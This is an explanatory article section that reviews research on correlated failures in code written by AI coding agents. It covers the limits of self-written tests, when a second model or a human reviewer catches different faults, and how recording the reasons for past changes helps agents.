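*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the first tests failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

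Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. By the study's figures, the remaining groups failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. In nearly all of those groups, at least two of the three programs probably had the same fault, so the majority was wrong.

### What a second check is worth

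A small calculation shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose a tester and a reviewer each miss a share m of all faults, and write ρ for the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The share of faults that gets past both is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each misses 20%, the tester misses 200 of every 1,000 faults. The reviewer then does this with the 200:

| Correlation | Caught by the reviewer | Missed by both |
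|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 |

A somewhat worse reviewer can therefore be the better choice if it misses different faults. A reviewer that independently misses 30% of faults lets 60 through, fewer than one that misses 20% with a correlation of 0.25. But independence doesn't make up for a much higher miss rate, since an independent reviewer that misses 60% lets 120 through.

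Failures in programs written by language models are far from independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models, many of them small or old, solve 224 programming problems. When five programs voted, groups from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. The single-model groups were still more reliable overall (94% against 91%), perhaps because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed the first tests.

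More accurate models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of accurate models were more likely than other pairs to agree when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly.

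### Tests by the author

When an agent misreads a request, its tests may contain the same misreading. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) checks this by having models write test suites from a specification alone, then running each suite on correct human code and on wrong code the same model wrote for the same request.

| Model | Suites that accepted the correct human code | Suites that rejected the model's wrong code |
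|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |

Fable 5's test suites missed most of its own wrong versions, as we would expect if the code and the tests were based on the same misreading of the specification. But Fable 5 wrote wrong code in only seven of the projects, so the 13% figure is very uncertain. The other models' suites caught more faults but also rejected most of the correct code. Some of those rejections may concern details the specification left open.

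A passing test by the agent that wrote the code can be very weak evidence that the code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. When an agent's final test passed, the stage passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. In a comparison restricted to the same tasks and stages, the rate was 52.9% after a passing test and 47.9% after a failing one.

Even when the code is correct, tests written by the same copy can miss faults introduced later. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services and tests for them. A second copy, which had not seen the first copy's conversation, then wrote its own tests. The researchers planted 46 faults to compare the two sets of tests. The first copy's tests caught 85% of the faults and the second copy's caught 95%.

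In one service, a retried payment must not charge the customer twice, even if the customer has started a new session. The author's code handled this correctly every time, but its tests never checked it. Another agent could later break that behaviour and still pass all the author's tests. The fresh copy, working from the specification, sometimes supplied the missing test.

Agents may miss some failures because of how people ask for checks. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents' own checks missed at least half of the failures in four kinds of task. But OpenAI's Codex caught every failure in one set once it was told what the checks were for.

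Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested whether agents notice problems that nobody mentions. They collected 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second repaired a defect introduced by the first, and gave agents only the first task. On average, eleven models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without introducing the same defect. When five of the models were given a description of the defect, they fixed it in 91% of cases.

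In one task, the requested change made a program read the same data source twice, although that kind of source can supply its data only once. All eleven models missed the problem, which takes one line to fix. The human author had missed it too. Patel and colleagues selected defects that people had missed, so the benchmark cannot show that agents are less careful than people, but it does show that many models can overlook the same problem.

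### Choosing a reviewer

Asking Claude Opus 5 to review its own patch raised the share of tasks it completed without the later defect from 24.5% to 35.9%, but lowered the share of original tasks it completed from 77.8% to 68.4%.

A reviewer from another company can also do both. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming problems and review the solutions without running them. The table shows the share of correct programs.

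| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs considerably, but they ended up no better than the programs Claude wrote itself. On these problems, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the program.

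In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. Sion and April also tried GPT-5.5 as their second tester, and it caught 85% of the planted faults, the same share as the author's own tests.

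A project could answer this question for its own code by planting faults and recording which ones each reviewer misses. Overall scores are not enough, because two reviewers with the same score may miss the same faults or different ones.

A person may add more variety to the checks than a second model. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that human maintainers fix. All the agents found similar kinds of bug, often logical errors that make results subtly wrong. Maintainers more often fixed visible failures and code that did not match its description. This difference may partly reflect what users complain about, but it suggests that people and agents would catch different faults.

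### Do copies fit together better?

Copies of one model write similar code. Nogueira and colleagues found that C++ programs by the same model had an average similarity of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for programs by different models. Two copies should therefore be more likely than two different models to choose the same name for a function or the same format for a date.

There is little direct evidence that this makes their work easier to combine. In *AgentRoom* (2026), two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 32.8 tests on a shared task, compared with 16.0 for Sonnet and Codex and 22.0 for Sonnet and Gemini. But the mixed pairs had only four and three runs, respectively, and an AI judge rated the work of Sonnet and Codex above that of the two Sonnets.

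Partners can also adopt each other's conventions as they talk, including worse ones. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) describes pairs of models solving mazes. Together, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one exchange that GPT-4.1-mini started, o3 partly copied the weaker model's way of describing the maze and stopped trying to work out the whole map.

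Even with similar habits, one copy of a model doesn't know what only the other has read. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), one agent that received a problem as two partial views kept 93–99% of the score it got with the full problem. When the two views were split between two copies of the model, the loss was three to ten times as large. The pairs that struggled in CooperBench were also copies of one model.

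A shared habit also has to match the existing code. If two copies both assume that amounts are in dollars, but the existing code uses cents, their parts will work with each other but not with the rest of the code.

Groups of different models do better when only one answer has to be right. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that on a logic test, a mixture of models that voted or debated beat the best single model by up to 14 percentage points. The parts of a program, however, all have to work together. It might make sense to have copies of one model write closely connected parts and have a different, equally capable model test them, but none of these studies tried that.

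### Reasons that disappear

A telephone engineer could often ask a colleague why a feature worked as it did, but a coding agent often starts a task with no memory of earlier ones, even if another copy of the same model wrote the code last week. The project's history keeps the final edit, but seldom the alternatives or the reasons for rejecting them. *Lore* (2026) calls this missing information the "Decision Shadow".

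An agent can lose access to its reasons partway through a task, when software shortens a long conversation to make room. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent could no longer see the passage where it had stated a decision. It kept to its plan in 40 of 70 runs, apparently because its later remarks and actions still reflected that plan.

Old instructions are hard to remove when nobody recorded why they were added. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked the instruction files that coding agents read in 1,867 repositories. The files more than tripled in length over their lifetimes, and only 0.9% of instructions came with a reason. Without a reason, a maintainer who wants to delete an instruction safely has to test it in combination with the others, because two instructions can each look unnecessary while the other is present. The median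 file has 39 instructions, which form about 550 billion subsets.

In a controlled experiment, Chakrabarti had AI models maintain such files for 51 rounds. Without comments, the files grew 211% larger than necessary. When the models could record in comments why they had added each instruction, the files were 1.4% larger than necessary, and the agents using them met the same share of hidden requirements. In a small trial on real repositories, using such comments to help remove instructions improved instruction-following by 17.7%.

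### Reading the history

Agents can partly make up for their poor memory by reading a project's code and history on request, and by searching every file for uses of the price function before they change it. But a history that records edits without the reasons for them can mislead agents, as seems to have happened when agents in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment overwrote their partners' work.

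Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution*, also gave agents the reasons for past changes. Their system turns each merged pull request into a card that explains the problem, the motivation and the solution, and links it to related cards. Across six models, the system raised the average share of tasks solved from 69.2% to 72.9%. Some of that gain may have come from its use of two agents to write patches and a third to choose between them. With one of the models, a single agent solved 76.4% of the tasks without the cards and 77.8% or 78.4% with them, depending on its instructions.

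The form of the record also matters. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave agents notes from earlier bug fixes. Short notes with separate sections for finding, understanding, fixing and checking the bug cut costs. A system built on these notes solved 27.6% of the tasks, compared with 24.9% without any memory, though that difference could be due to chance. The system also cost 17% less to run. Ordinary summaries and full transcripts did not raise the success rate, even when the researchers supplied the right one.

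These experiments measured how well agents did single tasks or followed instructions, so they don't show whether recorded reasons prevent clashes between changes. A note on the price function could not have helped an agent that wrote the refund page from an older copy of the code. But if the refund page also had a note stating its assumption, a reviewer could find the mismatch by searching the merged code.
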